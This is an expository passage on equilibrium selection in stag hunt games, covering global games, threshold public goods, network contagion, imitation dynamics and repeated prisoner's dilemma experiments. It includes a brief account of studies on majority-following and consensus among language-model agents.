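Van Damme and Carlsson derived this belief from small errors in what the hunters observe. Suppose each of the four hunters starts with no idea of a hare's value, then estimates it with a small, independent error. Anyone whose estimate is above 10 will hunt hare, because a stag is worth less even when the hunt is certain to succeed.

Now take a hunter whose estimate is exactly 10. At best, everyone with a lower estimate hunts stag, so all three others hunt stag only if this hunter's estimate is the highest of the four. The chance of that is 1/4, because the errors all follow the same distribution and the hunter can't tell from the estimate whether their own error is high or low. Stag is therefore worth at most 2.5, and the hunter chooses hare. The same argument then applies to successively lower estimates, down to 2.5.

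The argument also works upwards from low estimates. If hares may be worth less than nothing, hunters with negative estimates choose stag, and the same reasoning extends that choice to higher estimates, up to the same threshold of 2.5. Every hunter therefore hunts hare if their estimate is above 2.5 and stag if it is below, however small the errors are.

The potential function gives the same cutoff. If the potential is set at 12 when all four hunt hare, the first three hunters to switch to stag lose 3 each, lowering it to 3, and the fourth gains 7, raising it to 10. All four hunting hare therefore has the higher potential. The four switches happen with 0, 1, 2 and 3 others already hunting stag, so adding up the changes is the same as giving each of those numbers equal weight.

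Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe the same result for a very large number of players. In their example, investing pays v − 1 plus the share of others who invest, and not investing pays 0. If a player considers every share equally likely, the expected share is 1/2, so the player should invest when v is above 1/2. Small errors in the players' estimates of v lead to the same rule. Morris and Shin recommend assuming that every share is equally likely as a shortcut for finding the outcome in cases such as bank runs, but they don't claim that depositors reason this way.

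The derivation depends on the kind of error, though. Van Damme and Carlsson assumed a uniform prior and independent, identically distributed errors, and they couldn't say how far the result holds without those assumptions when there are more than two players. They also gave a counterexample based on Rousseau's story, in which a hunter abandons the stag when a hare passes within reach. If each of the four hunters has an independent chance e of meeting a hare too good to ignore, the others can still hunt stag in equilibrium as long as 10(1 − e)³ is at least 3, which allows e to be as high as 33 per cent. With 100 hunters, e can be at most about 1.2 per cent.

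Here, each hunter's luck is independent of the others'. In the model with estimates, all the hunters are looking at the same hares, so a hunter whose estimate is high has reason to think the others' estimates are high too. Van Damme and Carlsson thought that the appropriate model depends on the particular situation. A shared worry, such as a rumour about a bank, is closer to the model with estimates, while private accidents are closer to Rousseau's passing hare.

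### Larger groups can also help

The size of the group may be uncertain. In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) consider a new online platform for conversation. Staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. On average, one person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided.

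If the expected number of people is below about 1.07, the undecided stay out even if they expect all the other undecided people to join. Above about 6.41, they join regardless, because an enthusiast will probably be there. Between those sizes, it is an equilibrium for all the undecided to join and also for all of them to stay out. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that only one equilibrium remains if people receive slightly inaccurate signals of the expected size. Treating every possible share of undecided people who join as equally likely puts the cutoff between staying out and joining at an expected size of about 2.

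A larger group makes joining safer when one other member is enough regardless of group size, but it makes hunting stag riskier when everyone has to take part, as in the four-hunter game.

### When only some have to contribute

Many joint projects need contributions from a minimum number of people, but not from everyone. Suppose each of n players can pay a cost c. If at least m of them pay, everyone gets a benefit b, including those who didn't pay. Payments are not refunded, whether or not the project succeeds.

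A contribution changes the result only if exactly m − 1 of the others contribute. If each of them does so independently with probability q, contributing is worthwhile when

C(n − 1, m − 1) × q^(m − 1) × (1 − q)^(n − m) ≥ c/b.

Here C(n − 1, m − 1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 people from the other n − 1. The rest of the left-hand side is the probability that those people contribute and the remaining n − m don't.

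If all n players are needed, the condition becomes qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/b. With n = 4, b = 10 and c = 3, a contributor gets 7 if the project succeeds and −3 if it fails, while someone who doesn't contribute gets 0. Adding 3 to every payoff turns this into the game with four hunters.

If fewer than n players must contribute, a player can free ride, which means getting the benefit without contributing. The next table keeps the benefit at 10 and the cost at 3 and varies how many of the four players must contribute. The last column shows where a large population ends up if its members meet in random groups of four and the action with the higher payoff spreads.

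| Contributors needed | Contributing pays when q is | Stable shares of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.331 | 33% |
| 2 | Between 0.133 and 0.587 | 0% or 59% |
| 3 | Between 0.413 and 0.867 | 0% or 87% |
| 4 | Above 0.669 | 0% or 100% |

Only the last row is a stag hunt. In the first row, each player would rather someone else volunteered. The two middle rows combine the problems of the first and last, since contributors have to worry both that too few others will contribute and that enough will contribute to make their own contribution unnecessary.

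De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, showed that requiring more contributors can make cooperation easier to sustain. In a group of four where two or three contributors are needed, the chance that one player's contribution decides the outcome is never more than 4/9. If the cost of contributing rises from 3 to 5, contributing is therefore never worthwhile, whatever share of the population contributes, and contributors die out. When all four players are needed, contributors can still take over at the higher cost if they start above 79 per cent of the population, because each one is then likely to be essential.

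This result assumes that people can't tell who will contribute. If four people who know each other settle on three contributors, each of the three is essential and gains 5 by contributing. Excluding people who don't contribute also removes free riding. As van Damme and Carlsson noted, the game can then be a stag hunt even when success doesn't require everyone to contribute.

### What refunds change

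Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, compared games that refund contributions when too few people contribute with games that don't. Under both rules, it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number of people to contribute. A refund preserves all the pure-strategy equilibria and can add more. In the game that needs all four players, for example, it becomes an equilibrium for only one person to contribute, because the contributor gets the money back and nobody else can complete the project alone.

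With a refund, a contributor pays c only if at least m − 1 others contribute. If all four players are needed, contributing is never worse than holding back, and it is better when the other three contribute. The refund removes the risk that made this game a stag hunt, but everyone holding back is still an equilibrium because no one gains by being the only contributor.

If three of the four players must contribute, an incentive to free ride remains even with a refund. A player does better by contributing when q is between 0.413 and 0.867 without a refund, and when q is above zero and below 0.875 with a refund. The refund removes the lower limit, which came from the risk of wasting a contribution, and barely changes the upper limit, which came from the hope that others would contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved more generally that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart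 with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

A minimum project size, or threshold, doesn't necessarily help people coordinate. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) ran an experiment in which each group played once. Adding a threshold should have turned an ordinary public-good game into a coordination game with better equilibria, but the groups often failed to coordinate. Thresholds imposed by the experimenters were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive" over a range of thresholds and refund rates.

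### Stable mixtures in a population

In cooperative hunts, participants beyond the minimum number may still help. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia. For a certain kind of hunt, two lionesses aren't enough, three can succeed and four do better.

In their model, each contributor in a group of N pays c. If at least M contribute, the contributions are multiplied by F and shared equally among all N members, and otherwise they are lost. One more contribution brings the contributor Fc/N if at least M others contribute. If exactly M − 1 others do, it also releases their contributions and brings MFc/N. When the fraction of contributors in the population is x, contributing is therefore the better-paid action if

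(F/N) × [P(at least M others contribute) + M × P(exactly M − 1 others contribute)] > 1.

If F is larger than N, a contributor gets back more than c from their own contribution once the minimum is met. Depending on where it starts, the population then ends up with either everyone or nobody contributing, as in a two-player stag hunt. If F is smaller than N, people do better by free riding once they are confident that enough others will contribute.

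The simplest example is three people in a boat, two of whom must row. The expression in square brackets is then 4x − 3x², which is at most 4/3.

| Multiplier F | What happens to the share of rowers |
|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | It always falls to zero |
| 2.5 | It falls to zero from below 46%, and otherwise settles at 88% |
| 4 | It falls to zero from below 23%, and otherwise rises to 100% |

At F = 2.5, the population can settle into a stable mixture in which most people row and a minority free ride. If more than 88 per cent row, free riders do better and their number grows. If the share drops a little below 88 per cent, rowers do better. But a fall below 46 per cent ends rowing altogether. (The paper gives the lowest useful value of F/N as the expression in brackets at x = M/N, but the formula implies its reciprocal, which is 3/4 here.)

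These results are for very large populations. In a small one, imitation can work against contributors even when contributing is in their own interest. If the whole population forms a single group, everyone gets the same share of the benefit but only contributors give anything up, so free riders always do better. Pacheco and colleagues calculated an example with groups of 10, a minimum of 5 contributors and F = 12. In a population of 10, contributors always do worse than free riders. In a population of 20, they do better only when they make up about half of it. By 40, the pattern resembles that of a very large population, where contributors take over once they are common enough.

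### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested a threshold game in which players who fail risk losing what they already have. Each of six players started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, they lost the rest with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. Most groups missed the target, and even at a risk of 90 per cent only about half reached it.

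If everyone pays a fair share of €20, they each keep €20. If nobody pays, they each keep an average of €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. Paying is therefore better for the group only at the 90 per cent risk, so many of the failures in the other treatments were not financial mistakes.

Consider a simplified version in which each player pays either €20 or nothing. At a 90 per cent risk, paying leaves €20 if all six pay and an average of €2 otherwise, while not paying leaves an average of €4. This is a stag hunt with x = (4 − 2)/(20 − 2) = 1/9. For a risk of r, x is (1 − r)/r, so each selection criterion gives a lowest risk at which the players should pay:

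| Criterion | Players should pay if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Deviation-loss products | 67% |
| Harsanyi and Selten | 80% |
| Equal weights | 86% |
| Independent 50-50 | 97% |

At a 90 per cent risk, three of the four criteria select paying, yet about half of the groups failed. The real game was harder in one way, because players also had to settle who would pay how much. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012) points out that the game has many Nash equilibria. At this risk, any split that adds up to exactly €120 is better for every player than giving up, as long as nobody pays more than €36. However, being able to respond to earlier rounds made the real game easier.

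Later experiments varied the players' wealth, communication and grouping. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90 per cent treatment and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. As its title indicates, effort was unfairly distributed in the unequal groups. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) used groups of 3, 7 and 11, with targets of 60, 140 and 220 units, so that each player's fair share was always 20. It found that minimal communication could overcome the groups' inaction. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022), groups of nine had to raise €180, either together or in three subgroups of three. The results favoured Elinor Ostrom's idea of tackling climate change through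 many smaller units.

Theory also suggests that fear of a large loss can help groups cooperate. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, found in a population model that the risk of failing together can lead groups out of the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each following their own interest.

Players have to know what they need to do to avoid a loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that groups were almost certain to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it lay. Cooperation collapsed when the location was uncertain, but uncertainty about the severity of the consequences made little difference.

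Uncertainty about how many contributors are needed can remove the cooperative equilibrium even when uncertainty about the benefit does not. Suppose ten players can each pay 3, and each gets 10 if enough of them pay. If they all know that ten contributors are needed, everyone paying is an equilibrium. It remains one if the benefit is equally likely to be 5 or 15, because the average is still 10. If instead the number needed is equally likely to be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10, one more contribution makes the difference with a probability of at most 1/5, however many others pay. It is worth at most 2 and costs 3, so not paying is always the better choice and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the number needed is equally likely to be 9 or 10, a tenth contribution is worth 5 and everyone paying is still an equilibrium.

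## How the safe action spreads through a network

In the earlier many-player games, a hunter's payoff depended on the choices of the whole group. People more often deal with a few neighbours or colleagues, each of whom has other contacts. Suppose every hunter plays the 4-3-0 game with each neighbour separately but has to use the same action with all of them. A hunter with six neighbours gets 18 from hunting hare, while hunting stag gives 4 for each neighbour who also hunts stag, so stag is better only if at least five of the six hunt it. The belief threshold is now a share of neighbours, with stag a best response when at least 3/4 of them hunt stag and hare a best response when at least 1/4 hunt hare.

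In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked when an action can spread through a network from a small group. In his model, the population is infinite, nobody has more than some fixed number of neighbours, and in each round everyone chooses a best response to what their neighbours did in the round before. A finite group starts with one action and everyone else starts with the other. People choose the first action when at least a certain share of their neighbours took it in the previous round. The network's contagion threshold is the highest such share at which the action can still spread from some finite group to the whole population.

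### Hare on a line and on a lattice

Suppose the hunters stand in an endless line, each with one neighbour on either side. Everyone hunts stag except two hunters who stand next to each other. A stag hunter beside this pair has one neighbour of each kind, so stag pays 4 and hare pays 6. The stag hunters on both sides of the pair therefore switch to hare, their outer neighbours switch in the next round, and so on. The original pair keep hunting hare because each has the other as a neighbour. The number of hare hunters grows by two every round, and any given hunter on the line eventually hunts hare.

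On a three-dimensional lattice, each hunter has six neighbours: left, right, front, back, above and below. If a solid cube of hunters starts with hare and everyone else starts with stag, a stag hunter touching one face of the cube has one hare neighbour and five stag neighbours. Stag yields 20 and hare yields 18, so nobody outside the cube switches. No other finite starting group would convert the whole lattice either, because an infinite half of the lattice lies beyond the group's furthest member. Every hunter in that half has at least five neighbours who are also in it, so they all stay with stag.

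Morris calculated the contagion threshold for these and other networks. Hare spreads in the 4-3-0 game if the threshold is above 1/4.

| Network | Neighbours each | Contagion threshold | Does hare spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 | Exact tie |
| Square grid with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3/8 | Yes |
| Three-dimensional lattice | 6 | 1/6 | No |
| Three-dimensional lattice with diagonal neighbours | 26 | 9/26 | Yes |
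| Hierarchy, two subordinates each | 3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Hierarchy, five subordinates each | 6 | 1/6 | No |

On the square grid, a stag hunter with one hare neighbour gets a total of 12 from either action, so hare would spread if its payoff per neighbour rose from 3 to 3.01 but not if it fell to 2.99.

The table also shows that having more neighbours doesn't in itself protect stag hunters. Adding diagonal neighbours to the three-dimensional lattice raises the number of neighbours from 6 to 26 but more than doubles the contagion threshold, because a hunter next to the cube now has several neighbours inside it.

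### Why stag can't spread this way

Hare can spread from a finite group through some networks, but stag can't spread this way through any network. In his proof, Morris counts border links, our term for the links between people who have adopted an action and people who haven't.

Suppose ten hunters on the square grid hunt stag, no two of them are neighbours, and everyone else hunts hare. Each of the ten has four hare neighbours, so there are 40 border links between stag and hare hunters. To put an upper limit on how far stag hunting can spread, suppose that stag hunters never switch back to hare. A hare hunter switches to stag only if at least three of their four neighbours already hunt it. Each switch removes at least three border links and creates at most one, so the number of border links falls by at least two. At most 20 more hunters can therefore switch to stag, however the ten are arranged.

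The same count applies to any action that players adopt only when more than half of their neighbours play it. Each switch removes more border links than it creates, and a finite group starts with finitely many border links, so the spread must stop. The contagion threshold is therefore never above 1/2. Except in an exact tie, the risk-dominant action is the only one that players will adopt when fewer than half of their neighbours play it, so no other action can spread from a finite group.

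(This is the same limit of 1/2 that applied when a rare type of hunter drove out stag through the players' beliefs. Morris showed in a companion paper that the two kinds of model are formally equivalent.)

Risk dominance is necessary for contagion but doesn't guarantee it. Whether hare spreads also depends on how the people who haven't switched are connected to one another.

### Cohesive groups

Morris called a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside the group. In the 4-3-0 game, a group of stag hunters that is more than 3/4-cohesive always keeps hunting stag, even if everyone outside it hunts hare.

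Suppose people live in an endless row of villages of five. Everyone is a neighbour of the four others in their village and of one person in each of the two adjacent villages. If a single village hunts stag between two villages that hunt hare, each of its members has four stag neighbours out of six. Hunting stag earns each of them 16 and hunting hare earns 18, so they switch to hare. But if two adjacent villages hunt stag, each member has five stag neighbours out of six, and both villages keep hunting stag indefinitely. The pair is 5/6-cohesive, compared with 2/3 for a single village.

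Morris proved that only cohesive groups can stop contagion. The contagion threshold is the smallest p for which every group that leaves out only finitely many people contains an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group. In the row of villages, the threshold is 1/6, so hare can't spread from a finite group.

Where contagion fails, both actions can persist in the same network. The cube of hare hunters on the lattice is an example, since even those at its corners have three hare hunters among their six neighbours. Morris showed that such mixed equilibria exist whenever the share of neighbours an action requires lies between the contagion threshold and 1 minus that threshold, provided that the number of people within n steps of a person doesn't grow exponentially with n.

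That condition also helps explain which networks have thresholds close to 1/2. An action that spreads quickly reaches people who have few links to one another, so each of them has only a few neighbours who have switched. The action does better when it spreads slowly through overlapping circles of neighbours. Morris shows that the threshold is close to 1/2 if the number of people reached grows more slowly than exponentially and people far from the starting group have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it.

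Real acquaintance networks don't obviously meet the growth condition. Stanley Milgram estimated that each American knew about 500 people, and Morris cited his finding that two randomly chosen Americans were typically about five acquaintances apart. If 200 million people stood in a circle and each knew the nearest 250 on either side, the typical distance would be 200,000 acquaintances. But short distances don't rule out contagion. Morris constructed a network in which most links are local but a few long-range links make the number of people within reach grow exponentially, and its contagion threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

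All these results concern a finite starting group. If everyone has a small independent chance of starting with hare, every possible arrangement of hare hunters will appear somewhere in an infinite network. Based on a result by In Ho Lee and Akos Valentinyi for large finite grids, Morris thought hare would then probably take over the square grid whenever it is risk-dominant. Hare still wouldn't take over the row of villages, because some adjacent pairs of villages start with no hare hunters.

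### How local contact speeds up the change

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) considers finite populations whose members make rare mistakes. In the long run, these mistakes lead the population to the risk-dominant action whether people meet everyone or only their neighbours, but the time this takes differs greatly between the two cases.

A group of 100 hunters all hunt stag. Each round, they revise their choices, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake. If everyone plays with everyone else, the others switch to hare only after 25 hunters hunt it by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 10²⁷ rounds. If they stand in a circle and play only with the hunters on either side, two adjacent mistakes are enough. Such a pair appears about once in 100 rounds, and hare hunting then spreads to everyone within 49 more rounds. To return to stag,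 the hunters would need at least 50 mistakes, because any two adjacent hunters who keep hunting hare can start the spread again.

Under universal contact, the wait is even longer in a larger population. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains that the speed on a circle doesn't depend on population size in this way. In a large society where everyone meets everyone, the starting point will decide what people do for any period of interest, so a prediction about the very long run is of little use, but on a circle the same prediction can matter within a lifetime. Fast change doesn't require contagion. Morris noted a result by Peyton Young that it is enough for everyone to belong to some small, close-knit group.

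The difference between circles and closed groups has some experimental support. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Those in fixed groups of three quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A fixed group of three has no outside neighbours from whom hare could spread.

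*Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports the same difference, but two of its other findings fit the theory less well. The number of neighbours on the circle made no difference in the long run. People on a lattice chose the payoff-dominant action less often than people on a circle with the same number of neighbours, although hare spreads less easily by best response on a lattice.

### Copying neighbours who do well

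So far, hunters have chosen a best response to their neighbours. Suppose instead that each hunter copies whoever earned the most among themselves and the people they can see. Consider three adjacent stag hunters on a line of hare hunters, where each hunter's payoff is the sum of what they earn with both neighbours.

| Hunter | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Middle stag hunter | 8 |
| Stag hunter at either end | 4 |
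| Any hare hunter | 6 |

If people see only their immediate neighbours, nothing changes. The hare hunter next to the three stag hunters sees payoffs of 4 and 6 and keeps hunting hare. The stag hunter at either end of the three sees the middle one's payoff of 8 and keeps hunting stag. If people can see two places in each direction, the nearest hare hunter also sees the 8 and switches to stag. The group of stag hunters then grows by one at each end every round.

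Each new stag hunter's payoff falls from 6 to 4 at first, so a hunter who chose best responses would not have switched. The payoff rises to 8 a round later, when the next hunter along has switched too. Hunters who copy the most successful person ignore the risk of being the last stag hunter in the row, and that risk stops stag from spreading when hunters choose best responses.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and Efficiency*, proved a general version of this result for arbitrary networks. If people can see far enough beyond those they play with, and interactions are not too widespread, only the efficient action can spread from a small group to everyone. This holds even when the other action is risk-dominant, which reverses Morris's result.

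Alos-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2014), in *Imitation and the role of information in overcoming coordination failures*, studied games where a player's payoff depends on the lowest effort among those involved. They found that imitation leads to inefficient conventions on any network if people see only those they play with.

In a stag hunt, larger neighbourhoods can make up for the lack of wider information. Suppose each hunter in the 4-3-0 game plays with three people on either side and sees only those six. In a block of six stag hunters, the middle two each get 20, while every hare hunter gets 18. The nearest hare hunters can see a stag hunter who gets 20, so they switch to stag and the block grows.

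The rule requires little reasoning, but it assumes that people can see what others earn and that they would eventually earn as much by taking the same action. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *Imitation, network size, and efficiency*, add that many of the theoretical results guarantee full convergence only in the long run, which may be too restrictive in practice.

### Choosing one's partners

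Hare spreads by best response because a stag hunter with hare neighbours cannot leave them and must either keep hunting stag or switch to hare. In Jeffrey Ely's model, which Weidenholzer's survey describes, people can leave. They live on two islands, play only with others on their own island, and can move whenever they revise their action. If everyone hunts hare on one island and a single person moves to the empty one to hunt stag, the others do best by following and hunting stag there, for an average payoff of 4 instead of 3.

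Limited space weakens this effect. In a model by Ahmed Anwar, each island can hold only part of the population. For the 4-3-0 game, his condition implies that stag survives on one island if each can hold more than three-quarters of the population, and that otherwise both islands end up with hare.

People may also choose their partners one by one. Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied a model in which players choose both an action and their links. In the modified version that Weidenholzer presents, a player pays a cost k for each link they form and gets payoffs only from those links. With the 4-3-0 payoffs and k below 3, a hare hunter links to everyone and gets 3 − k per link. A stag hunter links only to other stag hunters and gets 4 − k per link. If a share s of the others hunt stag, stag is better when

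s × (4 − k) > 3 − k, or s > (3 − k)/(4 − k).

The threshold stays at 3/4 when links are free, but falls to 1/2 when each link costs 2 and to 1/3 when each costs 2.5. In the long run, players therefore hunt stag if links cost more than 2 and hare if they cost less. Costly links help stag hunters because stag hunters don't pay for links with hare hunters, which would earn them nothing.

Easy movement favours stag in Ely's model, while cheap links favour hare in this one. Weidenholzer traces the difference to how payoffs are counted. Ely's players care about their average payoff, so a few good partners are better than many mediocre ones. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players add up the payoffs from all their links, so linking to many hare hunters is attractive. Limiting the number of links favours stag, because each link to a hare hunter then takes the place of a possible link to a stag hunter.

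### Language models that follow the majority

An action can also spread simply because it is common. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether groups of language-model agents agree on one of two options when they have no reason to prefer either.

Each group started evenly split. The program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. The options had meaningless names, such as single letters, because models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". The program also swapped the names at random to cancel out any remaining preference.

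An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), lists ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, all from mid-2024 or before. If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(bm) + 1].

The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. Suppose 60 per cent of the others support the first option, so m = 0.2. The agent chooses it with a probability of 50 per cent if b = 0, 60 per cent if b = 1 and 77 per cent if b = 3. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to point the same way. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and went against small majorities to some extent.

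When b is below 1, a majority tends to dissolve. A group of N agents can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if b is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, b also fell as the group grew, so beyond a certain size, groups could no longer be expected to agree.

| Model | Estimated largest group that agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
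| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

More capable models generally had higher limits. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The evidence for the largest groups is weaker, since the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree at 1,000 agents was measured in a single run.

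Agreement is less reliable in other tasks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language-model agents exchange messages to settle on a common number, and the agents again had no preference about which number it was. They often failed even when none of them was trying to disrupt the group, and larger groups did worse. In most failures, the agents ran out of time or stalled.

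The options in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment carried no payoffs, so it measured conformity, not a preference for the safe action. In a stag hunt, following the majority and choosing the best response can lead to opposite outcomes. If everyone in a large group can see everyone else and 60 per cent hunt stag in the 4-3-0 game, agents who strongly follow the majority will probably all end up hunting stag, while agents who choose best responses will all hunt hare.

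## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas as stag hunts

The hunters in those networks met the same neighbours in every round but never considered how their choices would affect what those neighbours did next. Players who look ahead can have a reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round. If a defection ends the other player's cooperation, the defector can lose more in later rounds than they gained.

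In a prisoner's dilemma, T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. The example here uses T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12. After each round, another follows with probability d, so a game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, or two rounds at d = 1/2 and four at d = 3/4.

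### Two plans and four totals

A player can follow infinitely many plans in such a game. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) simplified the game to two plans. One is to defect in every round. The other, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. The table gives the row player's expected total payoff.

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
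| **Grim trigger** | R/(1 − d) | S + dP/(1 − d) |
| **Always defect** | T + dP/(1 − d) | P/(1 − d) |

With the example's payoffs, the totals change with d as follows:

| d | Both use grim trigger | Grim trigger against a defector | Defector against grim trigger | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 12 | 50 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 80 | 37 | 75 | 50 |
| 3/4 | 160 | 87 | 125 | 100 |

At d = 0 this is the one-shot dilemma. At d = 1/2 and d = 3/4 it is a stag hunt, with grim trigger as stag and always defecting as hare, because each strategy is the best response to itself.

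This stag hunt has the structure of Aumann's game, since a defector also does better when the other player cooperates. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo 2015) illustrates the problem with Aumann's own payoffs. For example, a dilemma with T = 10, R = 9, P = 7 and S = −14 has totals of 27, 24, 21 and 0 at d = 2/3, three times the 9, 8, 7 and 0 in Aumann's table.

### Two thresholds for the future

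A player who leaves the grim-trigger equilibrium gains T − R in the first round and then loses R − P in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so the deviation loss is

d(R − P)/(1 − d) − (T − R).

Cooperation is an equilibrium if this is at least zero, which means

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, that is 10/25, or 0.40.

A player who leaves the other equilibrium, by trying grim trigger against a defector, loses P − S in the first round. Both players defect from then on, so nothing else changes. Cooperation is risk-dominant if the loss from leaving it is the larger of the two, which gives

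d ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S),

with a tie at exactly this value. In the example, it is 23/38, or about 0.61.

S appears only in the second threshold because the first assumes that each player is certain the other will use grim trigger, so the payoff from cooperating against a defector doesn't matter. Risk dominance allows for strategic uncertainty, so a player has to consider S in case the other defects. If S fell from 12 to −13, the first threshold would stay at 0.40, but the second would rise to 0.76.

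The belief threshold for grim trigger is the loss P − S divided by the sum of the two losses. With S = 12, the threshold is 13/18 (0.72) at d = 1/2, 13/48 (0.27) at d = 3/4 and 13/138 (0.09) at d = 9/10. A longer future increases the loss from defecting against grim trigger, while the loss from cooperating once with a defector stays at 13. But always defecting remains the best response to a player who always defects, however long the future is.

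Harsanyi and Selten's theory doesn't lead to the second threshold. Blonski and Spagnolo point out that its tracing procedure works only for finite games. They add that S would not affect the result anyway, because the theory puts payoff dominance first and cooperation payoff-dominates defection whenever it is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives the threshold from axioms instead. Blonski and Spagnolo reached the same value by measuring how risky a cooperative equilibrium is compared with the safe one in which both players always defect.

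Economists who study cartels often assume that firms will collude whenever collusion is an equilibrium. But in a 2001 paper, Spagnolo and Blonski found that defection risk-dominates cooperation in many such cases, including some in which two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce.

### Six conditions in New York

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds with 266 students at New York University. They kept T, P and S at 50, 25 and 12, set R at 32, 40 or 48, and set d at 1/2 or 3/4. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game went on. When a game ended, the students started another with new partners. Each student played between 23 and 77 games, all with the same R and d. The last two columns show how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

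| d | R | Cooperation is | Belief threshold | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Not an equilibrium | None | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | An equilibrium only | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | An equilibrium only | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | Also risk-dominant | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Also risk-dominant | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Also risk-dominant | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

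Students responded only weakly to these differences in their first game, but more strongly with experience. In games that began after 110 rounds of play, first-round cooperation had fallen to about 6 per cent where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, and from 31 to 22 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. Where it was both, first-round cooperation had risen from 47 to 71 per cent.

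In the fourth row, d is 0.42 above the first threshold, and in the fifth it is 0.35 above, yet the fourth condition produced much less cooperation. The belief thresholds correctly predict which of the two conditions had more cooperation, but the margin above the first threshold does not.

Dal Bó and Fréchette call the belief threshold the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, meaning the range of beliefs for which always defecting is best. Once they included it in a statistical model of the students' last games, whether cooperation was an equilibrium or risk-dominant had no significant additional effect.

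Risk dominance didn't guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Whom they happened to be paired with also mattered. At d = 3/4 and R = 40, students whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation too.

### Evidence from 32 versions of the game

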